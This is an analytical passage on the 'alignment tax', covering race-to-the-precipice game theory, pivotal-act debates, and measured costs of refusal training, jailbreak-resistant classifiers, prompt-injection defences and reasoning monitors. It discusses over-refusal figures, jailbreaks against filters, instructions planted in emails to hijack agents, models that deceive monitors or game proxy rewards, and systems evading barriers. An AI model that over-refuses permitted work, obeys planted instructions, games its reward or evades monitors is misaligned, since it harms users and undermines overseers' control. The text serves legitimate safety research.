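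The list of confirmed payees, for example, adds nothing to the cost of training but makes the finished system too slow.

In Hubinger's analysis, imitative amplification could be competitive to train but still produce a system that can't solve some problems. In this method, a person answers questions with help from a model, the model learns to imitate the person with that help, and the cycle repeats. Hubinger thinks the training is likely to be competitive for general decision-making, because human language is a rich source of examples, but not for fine motor control. The method aims to produce the answers that an enormous tree of people consulting one another would give. If some problems need a flash of insight that no such tree can reproduce, the finished system won't solve them.

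Reinforcement learning in a complex simulated world that rewards honesty and cooperation can have the opposite problem. The finished agent might be able to do everything its owners want, but training it could be very expensive, because the agent has to gather its own experience and learns little from each attempt. The features that reward honesty may also make the world harder to simulate. A rival who trains on text alone could finish first. Hubinger adds that this wouldn't matter if reinforcement learning turned out to be the only route to powerful AI, since rivals would then face the same expense.

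His definition of training competitiveness is more lenient than Christiano's test. A team that is eight months ahead can accept a method that adds three months, even if that delay never shrinks as a share of the work. Whether the team can accept a method that adds ten months depends on what the other teams do.

### Why one careful developer is not enough

Christiano's strategic argument is that if aligned AI is less efficient than unaligned AI, the most efficient systems will by default come from the teams that accept the largest risk of catastrophe. A careful company can refuse to take that risk, but it can't stop its customers from leaving. Governments could require everyone to invest in alignment, but he calls this a huge headache even within one country. It is worse between countries, because a country that holds back its own AI industry may be overtaken by a less prudent one.

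*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this kind of argument into a small mathematical model. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

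A success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, but a rival's success is as bad as a disaster to them when e = 1.

If two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is, each team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level. When both take full precautions (a safety level of 1), each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.8 × 0.68, or 0.544. The rival has the same reason to cut, and the teams stop cutting only when both are at 0.5. A further cut to 0.4 would then raise a team's chance of winning from 50% to 59.5% but lower its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.238.

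Neither team can now gain by changing only its own safety level, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of a disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed careful.

The general solution balances the gain and loss from a tiny cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. It also adds ε to the risk when the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and loss are equal when se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), capped at 1. More teams (n) and more enmity (e) therefore lower safety (s), while a larger µ raises it because skill then matters more than haste.

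In this model, each unit of safety takes away one unit of capability. If it instead takes away k units, the score becomes c − ks. Dividing every score by k doesn't change who wins, and it gives back the original model with µ/k in place of µ. An alignment method that sacrifices less capability therefore has exactly the same effect as making skill more important. In the two-team example, lowering k from 1 to 0.8 reduces the risk of disaster from 50% to 37.5%, and lowering it to 0.5 removes the risk.

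However, the effect depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Price of safety | Risk: nobody's capability known | Risk: own capability known | Risk: all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
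| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that an AI race becomes more dangerous when the teams know one another's capabilities. In that case, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. If each unit of safety reduces a team's performance by one unit, the trailing team can overtake only by running with Δ less safety than the leader, for an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. It therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. If each unit of safety instead reduces performance by k units, this limit becomes Δ/(ke). For a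 leader ahead by 0.2 with a bitter rival (e = 1), the limit is 0.2 when k = 1, but lowering k to 0.2 allows complete safety.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that ignorance was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Developers now publish their results on shared tests, so the last column is probably closer. In that column, once the alignment tax is low, the risk falls roughly in proportion to it and reaches zero only when the tax does. This is a reason to want the tax as near to zero as possible, not just below some tolerable level.

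The percentages come from a simplified model and aren't forecasts. The model has a single race with a single winner, and no customer or regulator punishes a careless team along the way. It also assumes every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real teams could easily underestimate the risk, and would then cut safety more than the model predicts.

### One decisive task

Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers are wrong to try to match unaligned AI at everything. He wants the first developers of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with at least human-level ability across most tasks) to use it for a "pivotal act", one large task that stops anyone else from building a dangerous version. Under Arbital's *Minimality principle*, designers should have the first AGI carry out whichever pivotal act requires the least dangerous thinking from it.

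Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a system for limited tasks might be easier to make safe than one that pursues long-term goals on its own. The system can ask its users questions before and during the task. Its designers can restrict its abilities to what the task needs. A task also has an end, after which more effort achieves nothing. Finally, explaining what counts as curing cancer without harming patients may be simpler than explaining everything people value.

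Christiano objected in a discussion under that entry that the system operates "at an incredible disadvantage" if people have to supply every medium-term and long-term decision. The burden can grow exponentially, because people may need AI help to decide, and the AI helpers will also need people to make decisions for them. If each decision depends on ten others, people will have to make 10,000 decisions at the fourth layer down.

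To reduce the human effort required, he proposed a design that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would have said. He claimed that if the original system was safe and the person behaves sensibly, the new one should fail catastrophically only if it makes an obviously bad prediction. Yudkowsky accepted much of this but doubted that the limited systems worth building would predict people well enough at the critical moments. For example, if a person would give an essential warning in one round out of every hundred, the best guess for any single round is that the person gives no warning. A system that makes this guess every time would leave the warning out of all hundred rounds, with disastrous results.

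For a system with only one job, though, running costs hardly matter. If finishing that job would end the race, a developer could pay for thousands of hours of human attention. To be competitive, the system would then only have to be strong enough for the job and ready before anyone else's.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the task has to be very large. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this and offers it only as a slight overestimate of the power required. He says a system that is safe because it is weak does no good, since a less careful developer will build a strong one some months later. He thinks nobody has found a decisive task that such a weak system could do because there isn't one. The builders would therefore have to run a system that could kill everyone but has been successfully designed not to.

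So his alternative relaxes the competitive requirement but barely relaxes the other two. It also needs a substantial lead, and Yudkowsky himself expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. In the race model, a leader in sight of a rival can be fully safe only if its lead is at least ke, so a leader with a less competitive alignment method needs a longer lead.

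Christiano's point about coordination also applies to a team that acts alone. Such a team needs nobody's agreement, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he argues that governments would react, because a laboratory with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes a danger inside the laboratory too. The laboratory would have to employ people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its executives might reasonably wonder whether those employees would also act against them.

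Christiano also argues that no single act has to be decisive. Aligned systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risks convincingly, and take up opportunities that would otherwise let an unaligned system grow explosively. They could run factories, write software and manage defence about as well as unaligned systems, so most people could hold their own against a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. All of this depends on competitive alignment, because aligned systems must do these jobs well enough for people to choose them.

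A defender of pivotal acts can reply that matching the other side isn't enough if attacking is easier than defending. One unaligned system that can build a deadly pathogen might defeat a hundred equally capable aligned ones. Christiano expects people to handle such technologies as they arise, with better defences, laws and treaties, and eventually perhaps a strong world government. He adds that with aligned AI doing much of the thinking, people could do the equivalent of decades of work on the problem in a few years. The main disagreement is therefore about whether these responses would be in place before an attack could succeed. Competitive alignment doesn't remove the danger if one attack can succeed first, but nobody needs a pivotal act if the responses usually come in time.

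### Competitive enough

Carlsmith, whose objection is milder, thinks "adequately competitive safety" is enough. This means the alignment tax is low enough, given the actual competition, that no loss of control results. Under "fully competitive safety", by contrast, a careful developer can keep pace with even extremely incautious rivals all the way to the most powerful AI possible. He points out that nearly everyone has a reason to avoid losing control of AI, so careful developers may be able to win over reckless ones by sharing what they know about the risks or by giving them the safety techniques.

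The race model partly supports him. When nobody's capability is known, teams will still choose full safety if its performance penalty is at most µ/(en), which is 0.5 in the two-team example. A researcher who insisted on a smaller penalty would reject methods that work.

But the threshold depends on facts about the competition that the researcher doesn't know. Suppose a group designs a method with a performance penalty of 0.5 because it expects two teams to compete, but five do. The threshold is now 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. A method with a penalty of 0.1 would have been safe in both cases. Christiano's strict standard is meant to prevent this sort of mistake.

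A shared fear of disaster isn't enough by itself either. Every team in the model already values a disaster at zero, and they cut their precautions anyway. Better information about the risks would help teams that underestimate them, which is probably what Carlsmith has in mind. But it wouldn't change the incentives of a team that understands the risks and expects its rival to cut precautions.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Carlsmith is defining success and Christiano is choosing a research target. Carlsmith also concedes that a developer could solve the alignment problem in his sense too late, when less careful developers already held too much of the power. That developer would at least have safe, superintelligent help in dealing with the others. But if its alignment method took many extra resources, much of that help would go towards making up for the disadvantage.

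### Slowing everyone down

The remaining alternative is to keep the uncompetitive method and make sure that every team uses it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend this where the race is most dangerous. Teams could share discoveries, merge into joint projects or agree on common aims, which would reduce enmity and the number of competitors. They could also agree not to cut any precautions.

The two-team example shows how attractive such an agreement is, and how the alignment tax threatens it. If both teams keep to full safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5, however large the tax. The table shows a team's expected payoff if it secretly cheats by the amount that benefits it most, with µ = 1, e = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. In the last column, inspectors catch some cheats, and a team that is caught gets nothing.

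| Price of safety | Payoff from keeping the agreement | Best payoff from cheating | Detection rate needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 37% |

This calculation illustrates Christiano's reply. He accepts that society will be able and willing to sacrifice something for alignment, but a larger sacrifice makes coordination harder, and he wants researchers to make it as easy as they can. At a price of 0.5, the agreement needs no inspectors. At a price of 4, inspectors have to catch more than a third of cheats, which is difficult because software is easy to hide.

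He isn't optimistic about coordination without technical progress. He says that holding off on building powerful AI would require a kind of cooperation between countries that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would meet such a challenge at about 50%, and he lowered it after watching the response to COVID.

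Yudkowsky agrees about the difficulty. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that if the most powerful actors all hold back, they only delay when weaker ones can build AGI, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops everywhere. But he and his colleagues draw a different conclusion. Since 2023, MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and has called for an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than humans. Researchers have also drafted the full text of an agreement to hold back superintelligent AI until people can build it safely. The draft comes with a staged plan for implementing it and methods for finding existing AI chips and bringing them under monitoring.

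Relying on enforcement makes sense for someone who believes that competitive alignment is out of reach. The alignment tax then stays high whatever researchers do, and the only way to lower the gain from cheating is to catch more cheats. Christiano's reply is strongest if the tax can still be reduced, and nobody has shown that it can't. Even then, researchers may need an agreement to give them time to develop methods with a lower tax, and the agreement may break down before it has done its job if those methods don't arrive. If the tax stayed the same during a halt, enforcers would have to keep catching cheats at the same high rate throughout, while better chips and algorithms enabled more and more people to cheat.

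## What safety costs in systems measured so far

Christiano's test concerns the share of a whole budget spent on alignment, and nobody has published that share for a real system. Researchers have measured parts of it, which fall into four kinds. A system may lose capability, so that the payments system, for example, misreads more contracts. It may need extra computation to train or run, such as a second program run over every invoice. It may refuse legitimate requests, such as an honest supplier's bill. Or its developers may have to give up a design that would have worked better, such as one that lets a supplier's email decide what happens next.

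Developers can often reduce one drawback of a safety measure by increasing another. If a filter blocks too many honest customers, they can make it less strict, but they may then need a larger and more expensive filter to stop the same attacks. A low figure for one drawback therefore means little without figures for the others.

### The first measurements

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) as the first study of the alignment tax. The Anthropic study tested a very light intervention, a text placed before each conversation that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant at work. This did not make large models perform worse.

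*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) reports that InstructGPT, made by training GPT-3 on people's preferences between answers, did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in removed much of the loss. For the largest model, the extra training took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

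### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers usually train this skill into a model that can already chat, and the new training can undo some of the original model's safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the best reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as ordinary ones. Developers therefore add another round of safety training at the end.

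Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much accuracy models lose in this last round of training. They took three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all made from the same chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, and trained each on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They used two sets of answers. Those in DirectRefusal have a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain have long reasoning before the final answer. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing would score about 25%. It also shows the share of 1,000 other harmful questions to which the model gave a harmful answer.

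| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | Original chat model | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | None added | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | None added | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |
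| LIMO32B | None added | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2% |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made the models much safer, but it erased all the gains they had made on this test from learning to reason. Two of them scored below the chat model they came from. Over three tests, the average accuracy of s1.1-32B fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain.

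SafeChain reduced accuracy less, but it also improved safety less. LIMO32B lost eight points of accuracy and became no safer. DeepSeek32B lost only one point, which on GPQA's 198 questions is a difference of two answers and could easily be chance.

The safety training required little extra computation, taking about ten minutes on eight chips with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain. A developer who counted only chip time would miss that the model had lost half its accuracy.

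These figures come from one crude procedure, in which safety training comes last, uses very little data and may change every weight in the model. They don't show that safety requires a trade-off this large.

### Ways to lose less

Later researchers have tried changing how much of the model safety training can alter, which examples it uses, and the direction of each update.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suspected that ordinary training changes a model far more than is needed to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The weights in one layer form a grid of numbers, W, and ordinary training can change each number separately. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps W fixed and adds (α/r)BA to it, where B and A are grids with r columns and r rows respectively, and α scales the change. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 1, the developer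 trains 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

With the DirectRefusal data, r = 1 was enough to make models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters about as safe as ordinary training did, and they kept nearly all their ability in mathematics, science and programming. Scores fell slightly on some tests, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test jailbreaks, so these results cover only harmful questions asked directly.

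They also analysed a simplified mathematical model, in which the damage to an existing ability is roughly proportional to:

(rank used − rank the safety task needs) / dimension of the existing ability.

If refusing needs rank 1 and the developer uses rank 4, the excess of 3 does a tenth as much damage to an ability of dimension 1,000 as to one of dimension 100. The formula suggests that LoRA should protect high-dimensional abilities, such as reasoning, better than low-dimensional ones. Indeed, LoRA was no longer effective when the researchers used it to protect ordinary instruction-following. The same method may therefore do little damage to some abilities and a lot to others.

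Safety data usually comes from another model, and Xie and colleagues suspected that learning that model's writing style was what damaged the target model's reasoning. They had the target model rewrite the reasoning and answers in its own words before training it on them. This avoided about three quarters of the damage with DirectRefusal data, but only a fifth with another data set, STAR-1.

The safety gained in return for this loss is also hard to measure. With a third data set, R1-ACT, the models averaged 98.4% on three safety tests, with or without the rewriting, but they gave harmful answers to 40% of the questions on a fourth test.

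Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated the tax. They train on safety and reasoning problems together, and at each step they compute two gradients, one for each goal. If the gradients conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃ = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r,

where g_s is the safety gradient and g_r is the reasoning gradient. Suppose g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.6, 0.8). Their product is −0.6, so following g_s would undo some of the reasoning. The corrected gradient is (0, 0.8), which keeps most of the safety change and leaves reasoning alone.

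It leaves reasoning unchanged only when the step is very small, because the formula ignores how the gradients change during the step. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining loss has a nonzero upper limit, which depends on the sum of the squared step sizes. The table compares their 7-billion-parameter model with the one from Xie and colleagues. The two teams used different tests, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

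| Method | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 38.3% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal rewritten by the model | 57.8% | 48.7% | 38.3% | 96.3% |
| SAVeR² | 65.5% | 64.8% | 44.0% | 92.8% |

The average in the last row is impressive, but the score on one of the two programming tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The safer model also refused 22.3% of harmless requests that merely look suspicious, up from 4.7% for the original model, even after training meant to prevent such refusals. Without that training, it refused 47.7%.

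The comparison also favours SAVeR² because its model got extra training on reasoning problems during the safety training, and the original model did not. A fairer comparison would train both models on the same reasoning problems and add the safety data for only one.

There are hints that larger models lose less performance. DirectRefusal cut s1.1-32B from 91.6% to 48.8% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and cut the 7-billion-parameter version from 81.4% to 10.2%. But the two results come from different teams, which tested under different conditions. The results for SAVeR² show no clear trend. The average score rose by 1.5 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell by 0.7 for a 7-billion one and rose by 0.5 for a 14-billion one. The last gain depends on one extra correct answer in a 30-problem mathematics contest, and without that contest it becomes a loss of 0.2 points.

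### Filters around the model

A developer can make a model safer by putting other programs around it instead of retraining it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best case for studying whether the overhead of safety falls over time, because the company has published figures for several versions.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. The list might allow high-school chemistry and block advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of each kind, which the developers use to train two language models as filters. One filter checks what the user asks, and the other checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through.

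In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts against the prototype, no outside tester found a jailbreak that worked on all ten of the dangerous questions the researchers set. But its filters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. An improved method cut this to about 1.7% under the same constitution, and it blocked more attacks than the prototype in a sample of the testers' attempts. The testers hadn't designed those attacks against the new filters, so another round of testing might have had more success.

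For a narrower constitution about chemical weapons, the improved filters reduced the success rate of a set of new automated attacks from 86% to below 5%. They increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. Sharma and colleagues report that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. If, for illustration, 2% of conversations were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on those, they would affect 19% of chemistry conversations. The average refusal rate over all traffic therefore can't show whether the tool is still useful to chemists.

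A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four successive systems. The first was the team's own version of the earlier design. The second used a single filter that read each answer together with the question. The last two sent only suspicious conversations to the compute-intensive filter. "Serious breaks" are attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

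| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious breaks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap filter, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A rough calculation reproduces the drop from 27.8 to 3.5. Suppose the second, more compute-intensive filter uses 1 unit of compute per conversation. The first filter uses about a third of a unit and passes 10% of conversations to the second, so together they use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The last system replaces the first filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passes on about 5.5% of conversations,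 so the total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

These percentages are shares of the compute used by the earlier filters, not by the model. If the earlier filters still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the newest would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the protected models also changed.

This system also had the lowest rate of serious breaks, at 0.005 per thousand attempts against 0.019 for the earlier design. But that rate rests on one break in 198,000 attempts, which by the usual statistical method is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, higher than the earlier design's. Security is therefore fairly unlikely to have become much worse, but these figures don't establish that it improved. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks against the third system,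 using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

The probe's share of the computation shrinks as the model gets wider, as Christiano's falling-fraction test requires. The probe's work grows with the number of layers in the model times their width, while the model's own work grows roughly with the number of layers times the width squared. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 operations for each word or piece of a word, which is less than 0.001% of the model's own 54 billion or so. The compute-heavy filter's share could stay the same or rise if stronger models need stronger filters.

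So the fraction is falling here, at least for computation and over about a year. The refusal rate improved less steadily, and rose from 0.036% to 0.050% in the last step. Part of the reduction in computation came from newer underlying models and better engineering, which would help with almost any task, so the fraction may not keep falling this fast.

All these figures come from Anthropic. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend treating a developer's report as good evidence of what the developer did, but not as independent evidence of how safe its system is compared with others. Anthropic's figures deserve the same caution, since outsiders can't check its traffic or its computing bills.

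### Defences that rule out some designs

CaMeL, a defence by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, protects agents that read text from strangers, such as emails or web pages, in which an attacker may have planted instructions. It aims to guarantee this protection, whereas a filter learned from examples can fail on an attack that nobody thought of.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides the agent's work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts facts, such as a date or an amount, from untrusted text, but can't use any tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a written policy. In the payments system, a forged invoice could still supply a false amount, but it could not add a step to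 the program, and a policy could stop the system from sending money to an account number that came from an email.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of AI agents, while the same kind of agent with no defence completed 84%. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%, and it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the defence rather than the models. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as the undefended agent.

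The missing seven points understate what an owner gives up. No version of CaMeL can let an email's contents determine which steps the agent takes, because the guarantee forbids it. "Read this message and do whatever it asks" is a reasonable request when the message comes from a colleague, but a secure agent of this kind has to decline it or check with the user at each step. How much usefulness is lost depends on how often people make such requests, which a fixed list of tasks doesn't measure. The guarantee also covers only what the agent does, so planted text could still make the agent write a misleading summary.

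OpenAI has studied a different sacrifice. A monitor can check a reasoning model's written working for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test, before or after the model acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) measured how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from that working. Longer working generally made the behaviour easier to predict.

Developers can choose between a larger model that thinks briefly and a smaller one that thinks for longer. The two can be equally capable, but the smaller one is easier to monitor and uses more computation in total. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation a monitorability tax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the larger model writes 1,000 tokens and uses 5 units of computation per thousand, while the smaller one has to write 8,000 tokens at 1 unit per thousand. The smaller model then uses 8 units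 instead of 5, a tax of 60%. The user also waits longer, which may matter more than the extra computation.

Here the developer loses no capability but has to use a more expensive design every time it runs the system. This is worthwhile only while the model's written reasoning still reflects what the model is doing, which may not be true of newer models.

### When alignment makes a system more useful

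Some researchers have found that training on human preferences can improve a model's performance. In the InstructGPT study, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that similar training lowered small models' scores on standard tests but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

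A negative tax would remove the problem in the race model. No team would gain by skipping alignment, because its product would be worse. A negative tax would also explain why companies adopted this kind of training so quickly and without any treaty.

But the original GPT-3 is a weak baseline, because it had learned to continue text and often ignored what people asked. A careless competitor would instead sell a model trained to follow instructions as well as possible, including harmful ones, and leave out only the training to refuse. Developers call this a helpful-only model, and it is much closer to Christiano's unaligned benchmark. Preference training teaches usefulness and safety together, so a comparison with the original GPT-3 measures only their combined effect. A large gain from the usefulness training could hide a loss in performance from the safety training.

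Most of the other studies start from a model that already has some safety training, which hides costs in a different way. Huang and colleagues used models derived from a chat model that gave harmful answers to only 16.7% of the harmful questions. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model to judge how much dangerous detail an attacker had obtained, but they measured the filters' cost against the usual version of Claude, which had already been trained to refuse some requests. Their figures of 23.7% and 0.38 points therefore leave out any cost of that training.

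The negative tax is probably real for the parts of alignment that customers can see, such as following instructions and not making things up. Christiano's definition of an aligned system, one that tries to do what its operators want, includes these. A negative tax is less likely for protection against rare disasters, because customers notice that protection only when it gets in their way.

### Costs outside the tests

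Even with a perfect baseline, researchers would still have to detect the loss. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 no longer separated the best models well. If two models score near the top of an easy test, one of them may have lost an ability that only a harder test would reveal. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These methods matter a great deal when differences are as small as those claimed for the newest alignment methods.

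Most of these tests also consist of short, separate questions, whereas agents do long jobs in which one mistake can spoil the rest. Suppose safety training makes a model fail 1% of the steps it would otherwise have got right. A test with one step per question would show a loss of about one percentage point. If each job took 100 steps and the model had no chance to correct mistakes, it would finish only 37% of the jobs it used to finish.

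There is a larger gap between the failures in these studies and the ones that led Christiano to set his requirements. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for a Spanish swear word. The reasoning model gives the right word, which they count as a harmful answer. After training on SafeChain, it still tries to answer but gets the word wrong. The model became less accurate here without becoming safer, but nobody's control over AI depends on its answer.

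Christiano worries about a system that controls what its operators see, or that behaves well only while doing so serves some other goal. Refusal training, filters and CaMeL mostly protect against people who misuse a system or plant instructions for it. Of the methods above, only monitoring a model's reasoning directly targets the system's own intentions, and it helps people notice bad intentions but doesn't remove them. The small costs measured so far are therefore encouraging about preventing misuse. Nobody has yet built a method and shown that it keeps a very capable system honest when its operators can't check its work, so there is no cost to report for that.

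## Whether a method keeps working as learning improves

A safeguard can work reliably and add little overhead on this year's model, yet fail on a much more capable one. Christiano's requirement that methods be scalable is meant to exclude such safeguards. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, he expects it to rule out both hand-written reward functions and a subtler approach where engineers write down what people's values are likely to be and the system infers the rest from how people behave.

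### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016) proposes a stricter standard. Suppose an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. It passes the test if it would stay aligned or at least fail safely. If it would do harm, Yudkowsky considers the design faulty, even if nobody expects the AI to gain such power. He compares this to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. Engineers would fix the software even if the alignment were a century away, because the fault shows that the program handles some general case wrongly.

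Suppose the payments system would empty the company's account if a separate program didn't limit it to confirmed payees. The system fails the test, because its good behaviour depends on a barrier it might later get around. Yudkowsky accepts such barriers, but only as a backup to a design that shouldn't need them. One design he suggests would detect any new capability it gained and pause until its programmers had approved that capability.

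Christiano refers readers to the omnipotence test as a "more colorful" relative of his scalability requirement, but a method can meet one and not the other. Under the scalability requirement, safeguards can improve along with the system, as when the accountants check the payments system with help from its latest version. In the omnipotence test, a finished system becomes all-powerful overnight while its checkers stay the same, so a system that behaves well only because they can catch it will fail.

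A method can also produce systems that pass the test without being scalable. A system that switches itself off whenever it gains an ability passes, but if a method produces only such systems, better learning just gives the company a system that is switched off more often. Operators also lose control of the hardware in the test, whereas they keep it under Christiano's security requirement.

### A fixed reward under pressure

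Methods typically break down because the system gets better at raising its score while the way it is scored stays the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its choices. The smaller models served as proxies for the true reward.

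In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The more answers it has to choose from, the further the chosen ones move from what the model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues measured this movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, and d is its square root. If the starting model's average reward is 0, the true reward follows this curve:

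true reward = d(a − bd).

Here a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that gain. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.1.

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 × 10^43 | 10 | 0 |

The proxy score rises from each row of the table to the next. At d = 10, the chosen answer has a very high proxy score, but on average it is no better than the first answer the model would have written.

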